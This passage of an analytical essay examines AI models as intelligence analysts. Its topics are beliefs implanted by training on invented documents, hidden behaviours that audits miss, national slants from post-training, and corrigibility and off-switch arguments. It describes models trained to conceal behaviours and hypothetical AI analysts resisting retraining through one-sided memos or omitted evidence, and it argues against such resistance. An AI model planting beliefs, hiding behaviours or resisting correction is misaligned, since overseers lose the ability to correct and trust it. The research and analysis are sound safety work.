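The researchers first tested generality, or whether a model used the false fact when nobody had mentioned it. One model had learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In practical tasks, the trained models consistently used the false facts they had learned, except for blatant falsehoods. The effects could extend to surprisingly distant topics. A model with the wrong law of gravity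 changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. An AI analyst's false belief about Indonesia could likewise affect an assessment of trade policy that never mentions BRICS, and a reviewer would have little chance of spotting its influence.

The researchers then tested how robust these beliefs were. They told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief in the implanted facts only slightly. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and most models missed them unless the fact was implausible. Finally, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the fact was false. Most of the trained models kept their belief, and they often tried to persuade the challenger that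 it was wrong, citing details from the invented documents.

Such a model is responding reasonably to the information it has. It has learned from many documents that agree with each other, and a single critic disputes them all. Weighing the critic's arguments against this apparent evidence by the rules of probability might well lead it to keep its judgment. The evidence is faulty because all of it came from one source, and the model has no record of that. American intelligence agencies were in a similar position with Curveball's reports before the Iraq war.

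Blatant falsehoods were much more fragile. The model with the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model could check the claim against the rest of what it knew about physics. But intelligence estimates depend mainly on recent events and other governments' intentions, and a model's general knowledge is of little use for checking claims about these. In a separate experiment on a smaller Llama model, the researchers tried to detect the implanted falsehoods from the model's internal state. Their detector caught most of them, but it missed every false event dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

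The results for events after the cutoff need careful interpretation because even the untrained model often preferred the false version. The researchers started from real, surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and their false version was usually that the event had not happened. A model that knows nothing about a surprising event tends to find it more plausible that the event did not happen. This makes the experiment a weaker test of implanting, but it also unintentionally shows the bias that caused trouble in January 2026.

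Models held false facts much less firmly when the facts came only from a prompt than when they came from training. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 system prompts for each fact, and the models applied the fact in practical tasks but often abandoned it in debate. A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to believe facts supplied in a prompt. These models believed the facts more strongly than models that were only prompted, but they still gave them up more easily under several turns of push-back than beliefs from training. This difference protects a model against a liar who types a false claim. But an official who corrects an AI analyst can also use only the prompt, so a true correction is at a disadvantage against a false belief from training.

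Slocum and colleagues used far more documents about each false fact than ordinary pre-training would probably contain, so the experiment shows what is possible but not how often it happens. It is also uncertain whether the models believed the false facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role or may respond differently in other contexts. But a principal trying to correct an assessment faces much the same problem whether the model believes a falsehood or just keeps arguing for it.

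### What models know about their own knowledge

A model that could detect the limits of its knowledge could get help before making a mistake. Current models judge these limits poorly, sometimes overestimating their knowledge and sometimes underestimating it.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models chose the right answer with how often they claimed to know it, using questions about American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. GPT-5 was right 76 per cent of the time on facts that could not be answered by repeating the previous month's figure, but it claimed to know only 38 per cent of the full set. It also answered 61 per cent of the questions it said it did not know the answer to. More dangerously, Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021, but still claimed to know the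 answers for facts up to early 2023.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' cutoffs from their answers to 1,713 questions about news events. When asked directly, xAI's Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its knowledge of the news held up until September 2023. It still attempted about two-thirds of the questions about later events, and got most of them wrong. A model may not have a single cutoff. *LLMLagBench* put the end of Llama 3.3's training data at about October 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of economic figures ended more than two years earlier.

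Models can also correctly identify that new information undermines a conclusion and still keep the conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that a new fact can undo, such as the conclusion that a bird can fly, which no longer holds once the bird is known to be a penguin. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly identified that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4 per cent of cases, but it gave the right revised answer in only 20.3 per cent. An AI analyst that did the same with an estimate could describe the contrary evidence accurately and leave its key judgment unchanged, and a reader checking its tradecraft would conclude that it had properly considered that evidence.

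An agency also cannot rely on a model to admit its errors afterwards. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents predicted all 104 matches of the tournament and later reviewed their own predictions. They called 36 to 86 per cent of their wrong picks incorrect, depending on the agent. Not calling a wrong pick incorrect may sometimes be reasonable, because several favourites lost only on penalties after a draw. Still, an agent that picks the loser and finds nothing to correct will learn little from the result.

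### Whether more reasoning corrects a first opinion

Reasoning helps a model find its mistakes when it can check an answer for itself, as the experiments on flattery showed, but longer reasoning may also entrench them. A language model bases each word on the words before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the basis for the rest of its argument. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in and argue that a model can grow more confident in an answer without the answer becoming more likely to be right. Their evidence is thin. They tested one small model on 47 trick questions, and its calibration was actually best when it reasoned longest.

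He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, found a way to look for lock-in even when nobody knows the right answer. It relies on a rule of probability theory called the martingale property: a rational reasoner cannot predict which way its next change of mind will go. If you expect that an hour's thought will make you more confident of a claim, you should already be more confident now. The researchers therefore had another model rate how strongly a model leaned towards a claim before and after a step of reasoning, and fitted the line

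change in belief = *M* × first belief + a constant.

For a rational reasoner, the slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be about zero. If it is positive, a model that initially favours a claim tends to favour it more after reasoning. Suppose the score is 0.1 and a model begins 80 per cent confident in one claim and 30 per cent confident in another. One step of reasoning will widen the gap from 50 points to about 55 on average, whatever the facts are.

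He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from an online debating forum, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions, so entrenchment was strongest where the models were hardest to correct with facts. Telling a model to think critically made almost no difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate looked more promising for forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero, but several debates about papers still showed strong entrenchment.

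A positive score does not always mean that a model is stubborn. A model that started at 60 per cent on claims that deserved 80 would also move further in the direction it first leaned, and would be right to. However, He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in the combinations with scores further from zero. They did not systematically study newer methods of training models to reason, and they did not test how models respond to outside evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) later found that one open model broke the martingale rule early in a run of repeated answers to mathematics and science questions and then settled down, though a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

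*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces wrong beliefs through the full reasoning of three recent open models in 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots. In 68 per cent of the attempts, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at some point in 89.4 per cent of the attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5 per cent. In 58 attempts the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of those it returned to its original mistake. One model calculated where a falling block would land, stated the answer, and then submitted the square it had picked at the start.

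In 74 per cent of the failures, the model reported seeing something on the screen that supported its belief but was not there. The rate rose with the length of the attempt, from 58 per cent in the shortest quarter of each model's attempts to 85 per cent in the longest. An AI intelligence analyst that did this would be worse than one that was only stubborn, because its supervisor would see a detailed argument that appeared to be backed by observations.

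Ding and colleagues studied only failures, however, so their figures understate how often models recover. If a model noticed its mistake in time, it would usually have solved the puzzle, and the attempt would not have been in the sample. More reasoning also improved overall results for most of the models whose reasoning settings they varied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6 per cent of the puzzles at its lowest setting and 74.4 per cent at its highest, though Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly improved. More reasoning can therefore make a model more accurate while also making it better at defending its remaining errors.

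Models may also choose when to reason hard. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in Claude Opus 4.7 longer reasoning went with less biased answers on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side that their own values disfavoured, so they scrutinised convenient estimates less.

Strongly encouraging models to reflect did not dislodge what they had learned from false documents. Slocum and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3 think for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable, but this had almost no effect on its belief in six implanted facts. In the cake example, the model recalled that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F. Current models often reason for much longer, so the result may not hold for them. New information may correct a false belief better than extra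 thought does. In the few failed puzzle attempts where a model did switch to the correct belief, it nearly always did so after the screen showed that the puzzle had become unsolvable. For an AI analyst, the equivalent would be a new document or a search result.

### The forecasting record

Analysts can seldom check intelligence estimates against a known answer, so forecasting questions are the closest thing to a test of how well an AI analyst's confidence would match reality. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

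Models have forecast poorly without access to news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of questions from the betting site Polymarket. On events from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Prominent events were harder to predict than obscure ones only if they came after the cutoff. There were too few geopolitical questions to rank the models on that topic. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 questions, but a few confident mistakes could account for much of the difference.

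Systems that search for news and combine several models do much better, and by late 2026 the best of them match leading human forecasters on standard questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. In the summer tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance and down from 20 points a year earlier.

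Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. Few of the questions concern the novel geopolitical situations that governments ask about. The systems could also see market prices for many questions, and one older model's forecasts had followed those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found no forecaster on the leaderboard that had reliably beaten the price it was given. That weakens the claim that AI systems have independent insight, but the superforecasters had not reliably beaten the price either. Most questions in a secret assessment would have no market, so an AI analyst would have to work without market prices.

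Good calibration on average also does not protect an analyst from the failure of January 2026. Suppose an AI analyst gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 1,000 possible shocks and ten of them occur, so that its calibration is perfect. Its value for warning still depends on how it responds to the first reports of those ten. A tournament that averages over all 1,000 questions would barely register the difference between an analyst that investigates those reports and one that blames misinformation. Research on how models respond to new evidence is less encouraging than the tournament results. *EvolveCast* (2025), cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), tested how models revise their forecasts when such evidence arrives and found the revisions inconsistent and usually too small. An analyst that revises this way could start from a sensible 1 per cent and still be far too close to it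 when the second report came in.

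## How a developer's assumptions enter an analyst's judgments

An analyst that revises too little stays close to its starting assumptions, so it matters who chose them. In an AI analyst, many of them are developer's priors, the assumptions and leanings that a model has taken from its developer's choices. Post-training shapes a model's leanings on international questions, the officials who use the model cannot easily see those leanings, and training the model to resist its users protects the leanings from correction. Developer's priors could therefore survive every safeguard against political pressure, and an AI analyst that is independent of its principal may still depend on its developer. Researchers have directly tested the claims about post-training and visibility, but the claim about resistance is still mostly an inference.

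### Where a national slant comes from

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open base models, each from a different company, with the chat models that the same companies made from them by post-training. The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, while the other country says the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers tried 28 pairs of countries in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first country named would cancel out.

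Each model's lean towards China is measured in log-odds. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, +3 means about 20 to 1, and negative numbers mean a lean against China. The main results come from the 31 scenarios in which the models usually favoured the same country under both questions.

| Model and maker's country | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
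| Baichuan 2 (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 (France and US) | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 |

In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in its maker's direction. Qwen went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also preferred Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, to Bretherland, another invented country, so it was not just recalling facts about real disputes.

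That count is weaker evidence than it seems. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would go the same way 12.5 per cent of the time, although a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 3.2 per cent. For the three Western models, "the maker's direction" only means away from China. One of the six is GLM. Its base model behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training, and its chat model ended up close to neutral.

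The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had to answer immediately. When they could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's lean fell to +0.84, while Gemma's lean against China grew from −1.01 to −4.65. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company intended these shifts, which could be side effects of training a model to be helpful or cautious.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that models' political leanings start before post-training. They sampled the training text of three families of open models and asked the models about 239 statements, mostly on domestic politics, from European voting-advice tools. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions correlated at 0.88 with those in the text. Most base models already showed these positions,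 which persisted through post-training. Positions were similar across the pre-training datasets, which suggests that the slant came more from the web at large than from how any developer selected the text.

Both findings could be right. A model may learn opinions about welfare from the many web pages that argue about it, and acquire a preference between countries later. Or base models may have national preferences that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal, a possibility that Bladon and Bent leave open. The answer matters to an agency choosing a supplier because it can avoid one company's post-training by switching to another, but a slant from the web will come with nearly every model.

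*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on seven disputes between the United States and China. A model that agrees with whatever it reads will look biased if testers ask only one version of a question, so the researchers tested each claim and its reverse. For example, they asked whether a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then asked the opposite. A model that agreed with both versions would score zero.

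The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 on a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), and all five scored below zero. The five American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. Qwen and the French model Mistral were equally prone to agree with both versions of a claim, but Qwen leaned toward China (−0.73), while Mistral had almost no lean. The study tested one model from each company, so it can't separate the effect of a developer's country from other differences between developers.

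The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's country. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Switching from English to Portuguese moved the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the shift is specific to Mandarin. The most likely source is the Mandarin text that the models learned from. An agency could therefore get a different assessment from the same AI analyst if the analyst worked in the language of the country it was studying.

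Governments write some of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media's share of web data reaches 17.8 per cent in Uyghur. Governments can also influence a model's answers through its search tool. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that state-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of AI systems' citations to a country's outlets when users asked questions in that country's own language, compared with 6.0 per cent when they asked in English. A search would have corrected ChatGPT's denial of the Caracas raid, but on other subjects it could introduce a government's slant.

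### Judging a proposal by its sponsor

National slants also affect how models assess policies. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two dull proposals from 0 to 100. One was for a shared digital customs platform and the other for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the power supporting each proposal changed. The table gives the scores averaged across the two proposals.

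| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, when asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some discount may be reasonable, since other countries have grounds to distrust a system for sharing reports of cyberattacks if Russia sponsors it. Claude Sonnet's scores partly fit this explanation, because it marked Russia down by only 1 point on the customs platform but much more heavily on the cyber system. Gemini took 48.5 points off the customs platform for Russian sponsorship, which is harder to defend. Chupilkin mainly objects that a model may make such a judgment unasked and without disclosing how much it affected the score. The study is small, with ten runs for each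 combination of proposal and sponsor, but the gaps for the three American models are well beyond what chance would explain.

The best-known test of models on foreign policy is the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, from CSIS and the company Scale AI (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025). It gave seven models 400 scenarios and asked what a named country should do. In scenarios that offered a choice between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia.

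Qwen2 is Chinese and the other two models are American, so simple national loyalty can't explain these results. Two models from the same company can also differ widely. When the scenarios offered a third option, threatening force, the smaller Llama still chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one.

The benchmark has no right answers, so it can show that models lean but not which of them are wrong. It also tests advice, which an intelligence analyst does not normally give. A model that readily recommends force to Washington might also overestimate how likely Washington is to use it, but the benchmark did not test forecasts. The researchers tested the commercial models in December 2024, and the version published in May 2026, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added only DeepSeek V3, another model from 2024.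 The results are therefore poor evidence about what current models would recommend. They are better evidence for the routine audits that *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds) urges governments to carry out, because nobody could have guessed these leanings from the makers' names.

### What users and auditors can see

An official who reads one assessment at a time is unlikely to notice a slant. GPT-5 gave a proposal 66.6 when China supported it and 80.5 when the United States did, but the first score looks unremarkable on its own. Asking the model for its reasons helps only a little. In Chupilkin's experiment, the models tended to mention credibility when the sponsor was Western, and surveillance or ulterior motives when it was China or Russia. A reader could see what the model had considered, but not how much it had changed the score. Asking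 for reasons also changed the scores. It lowered DeepSeek's score for Chinese-backed proposals by 23 points and raised Gemini's by 19, so the reasons may not explain the score the model would have given if it hadn't been asked.

Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, compares an AI analyst to Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Soviet Union. Philby stole documents, but he also helped decide what his service believed about its Soviet opponents. An AI analyst doesn't have Philby's motive, but if it selects and summarises reports before a human analyst reads them, it too can shape what the agency believes without anyone seeing what it left out.

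Specialists can search a model more thoroughly for hidden behaviours, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such searches work. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. Four of the models subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in 16 separate runs. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

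With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the model under investigation to continue. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then undergone the stricter of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator's success rate on these models averaged 22.2 per cent across all its tools. The figures combine all 14 behaviours, so the preference for Russia may have been easier or harder to find than average.

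These rates may not carry over to a real developer's priors. Most companies presumably don't train their models to conceal a national slant, so a real slant should be easier to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted narrow behaviours, and they warn that leanings that arise diffusely in training may be harder to find. Their investigator was also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

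The investigator often failed because it did not know what to look for. Its tools sometimes produced good evidence of the hidden behaviour, but it misread the evidence or asked about something else. One such behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. An AI analyst whose slant appeared only in assessments of one country would be similarly hard to catch.

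Users cannot easily see a model's leanings in daily work, and auditors often miss hidden ones in an open-ended search. Testing for a particular slant that is already suspected is much easier and can require little hardware. Bladon and Bent measured Qwen's slant on a single graphics card.

### Whether resistance protects a slant

Several results suggest that a slanted model trained to stand firm would be harder to correct than one without that training, though none tests this directly. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, and a little over half of its slant remained. A user who suspects a slant can therefore reduce it by asking, but can't remove it. Slocum and colleagues' models defended false facts from their training against a persistent critic. When Shapira and colleagues told commercial models not to give in to users, the models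 also accepted fewer claims from credible sources.

It remains an inference because none of these researchers took a model with a national slant, trained it to resist its users, and then tried to correct the slant. The outcome is not obvious, since some models in Ma and colleagues' experiments learned to resist pressure while staying open to evidence. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving Qwen the same training, then offering it equally strong evidence for and against China's account of a dispute to see whether it had become more reluctant to accept one than the other.

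They would need to test both kinds, because a slant can lie in how much weight a model gives to different sources. Suppose two equally reliable governments give opposite accounts of who fired first in a border clash, and each is four times as likely to give its account if that account is true as if it is false. The two reports should cancel out, so an analyst that began at 50 per cent should stay there. A slanted analyst might assign the favoured government's report a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other's only 1.5. It would then give the favoured account a probability of 73 per cent, rising to 95 per cent after three such pairs of independent reports. This analyst updates on every document it receives, so it would pass a test of rational updating like Ma and colleagues', in which the evidence came from neutral reference notes.

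A more pliable analyst would not solve the problem, because an office that shared the developer's slant would only strengthen it.

### One model in many agencies

A slant does less damage if another agency's analyst can catch it. Suppose five agencies each have an analyst that answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together on about one question in 3,000. If they all use the same model and get the same answers, all five will be wrong together on one question in five.

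Agencies can end up making the same errors even if none of them makes a bad choice. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave them worse off as a group, because they all fail on the same cases.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much a second opinion from the same model is worth. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as

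*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. Across four small open models answering questions about common misconceptions, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 hardly helped. Between different companies' models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

Post-training was partly responsible for the correlation between a model's copies. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after training on people's preferences between answers. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The developer's choices therefore affect how similar a model's copies are, as well as which way they lean.

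The evidence closest to intelligence work comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

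That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. Two forecasters who always gave forecasts close to 50 per cent would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

Multiple-choice questions can help show whether models share errors, because two models can both be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more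 accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get judgments that are less independent than those from two less accurate models.

But picking at random may be the wrong comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. Some wrong answers tempt almost everyone, including people. Tieman and Markou allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, pairs of models that wrote in the most similar ways scored 0.17 on shared mistakes, and the least similar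 pairs scored 0.09. Models share more mistakes than tempting answers explain, but the excess is much smaller than comparisons with random picking suggest.

The CIA's plan to use several suppliers should therefore help, though less than one might expect from the number of suppliers. It would help least with a national slant. The three American models in Chupilkin's experiment came from three competing companies, and all rated proposals lower when China or Russia supported them.

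### Human analysts have priors too

This problem may not be unique to machines. Israel's analysts relied on the assumptions known as the Concept in 1973, and some of the CIA's analysts had their own reasons for doubting that arms were passing through Sihanoukville. Ministers have preconceptions too. Models may even have learned their assumptions from people. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters had erred on much the same subjects as the models later did, though the comparison covers only five subject areas.

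The objection is right that a slant alone is no reason to reject an AI analyst. The studies of national slant did not test human intelligence analysts, so they cannot show whether the models are more biased than the people they would assist. An agency that replaced a biased officer with a less biased model would improve its work.

A single model's priors could affect more analysis than a single person's, because the model could draft for every desk in every agency. A human analyst who dislikes a country usually covers one region, and colleagues who do not share the dislike read the drafts. Qwen's lean towards China was almost the same on heated subjects, such as sovereignty, as on routine ones, such as trade and maritime boundaries. A developer can also change such a lean everywhere at once by releasing a new version, whereas an agency's staff changes slowly.

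A minister's preferences are usually public, and voters or a head of government can remove the minister. Officials who rely on a company's model may not know the company's preferences and have no such power over it. But a model can be tested more thoroughly than a human analyst. No human analyst would answer the same question 64 times in slightly different wording, as Guey and colleagues' models did. Testers can also copy a model, examine its internal state and change one word of a question to see what happens. Graves argues that an agency that can inspect a model in these ways but does not will find that choice hard to defend. She recommends rechecking models periodically, as agencies do with officers who hold security clearances.

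The developer can study the training data and the model's internal workings but does not see the agency's secret assessments, while the agency sees the assessments but may know little about the training. If someone discovers a slant after six months, the developer can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which estimates the slant affected and who has already acted on them. To do that, it would need a record of which reports the model selected, summarised or left out for each estimate.

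## When an analyst that thinks it is right should give way

An agency that discovers a bias in its AI analyst will want to correct the model, but the model may be sure its judgments are sound. Whether it should give way depends on whether its principals are asking it to reconsider a judgment, to report a finding it does not believe, or to accept being stopped, overruled or retrained.

The Venezuelan case had something close to each: Joe Kent's instruction to "rethink" the assessment, the request in a leaked email for a version that nobody could use against the director or the president, and the dismissal of the council's acting head.

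An AI analyst should normally agree to reconsider, because reconsidering doesn't commit it to a particular answer and even a badly motivated question can expose a gap in its analysis. It should refuse to present a finding it doesn't hold as its own, because that would mislead every reader of the report, including those who never pressed for anything. It can still write up a minister's interpretation and label it as the minister's. Accepting being stopped or overruled doesn't require the analyst to assert anything false. A president, for example, can act on the opposite assumption while the assessment stays on file unchanged.

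A principal who asks the analyst to reconsider every morning until its answer changes is in effect demanding a finding. So is one who orders engineers to retrain it until it reports that Venezuela directs the gang.

### Dissent without resistance

Some developers favour a rule under which an AI system may object to a correction but must do nothing to prevent it. An AI analyst following this rule could record its disagreement, set out its evidence and decline to endorse a finding, but it could not hide documents, mislead the engineers or copy itself to another computer. Researchers call a system that accepts correction in this way corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the standard definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational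 agent would by default have reasons to resist.

The main argument for the rule is that wrongly resisting usually does more harm than wrongly giving way. If an agency retrains a sound model by mistake, it loses some accuracy until someone notices and restores the old version. If a faulty model blocks a repair, it goes on misleading every office that uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first mistake does 1 unit of harm and the second does 30. An analyst that blocked retraining only when it was 95 per cent sure, and was right in 95 per cent of those cases, would prevent an average of 0.95 units of harm per attempt and cause 1.5. It would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time to break even. The rule also preserves much of the benefit of an analyst that is right, because the people in charge still hear its objection.

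The rule could help whoever controls the analyst's training. A leader who cannot sway the analyst can have it retrained or replaced, which is easier to hide than dismissing a person. When Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the press reported it, and Collins still knew what the council had found and why. A retrained model may retain nothing of its old judgment, and outsiders may never learn that it changed.

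The risk of political corrections is a good reason to restrict who may order retraining and to make them do it where others can see. It is a weaker reason to let the analyst resist, because the analyst would have to decide which corrections were political using the same judgment that the corrections are meant to check.

The rule is also harder to apply to an analyst than to a robot, because an analyst acts mainly by writing. *ARCHES* describes a hypothetical employee who ignores criticism and avoids being fired, perhaps through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. An AI analyst could do something similar by writing a one-sided memo arguing that retraining it would endanger the country, or by leaving a critic's best evidence out of a summary. The rule therefore has to let the analyst dissent in writing without letting it mislead. The analyst should take its objection to the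 people responsible for the decision and include the evidence against its own view.

Sometimes giving way would be disastrous. Suppose an AI analyst had concluded on 4 October 1973 that Egypt was about to attack, and Eli Zeira had ordered it switched off. Under the rule, it would have repeated its warning and then allowed the shutdown. Supporters of the rule have to accept such losses, because nobody at the time could have distinguished this analyst from one that was equally confident and wrong.

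### Why a machine might accept an off switch

A machine that only obeys the rule because someone forces it to may look for a way round it. Some researchers have therefore tried to show mathematically that a well-designed machine would want to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what the person wants. It is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

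- act at once, which is worth *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

The person knows *U*, so if they never choose wrongly, a robot that waits gets *U* when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Such a robot would take the person reaching for the switch as evidence that the action was a bad idea.

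The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the person makes the wrong choice equally often in both cases. The table shows how the robot's confidence affects what it gains by waiting.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is worse than acting |
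|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is 80 per cent sure should wait even for a person who is wrong a quarter of the time. At 99 per cent, it should wait only for someone who is almost never wrong. The last row matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof that a robot certain of *U* has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person.

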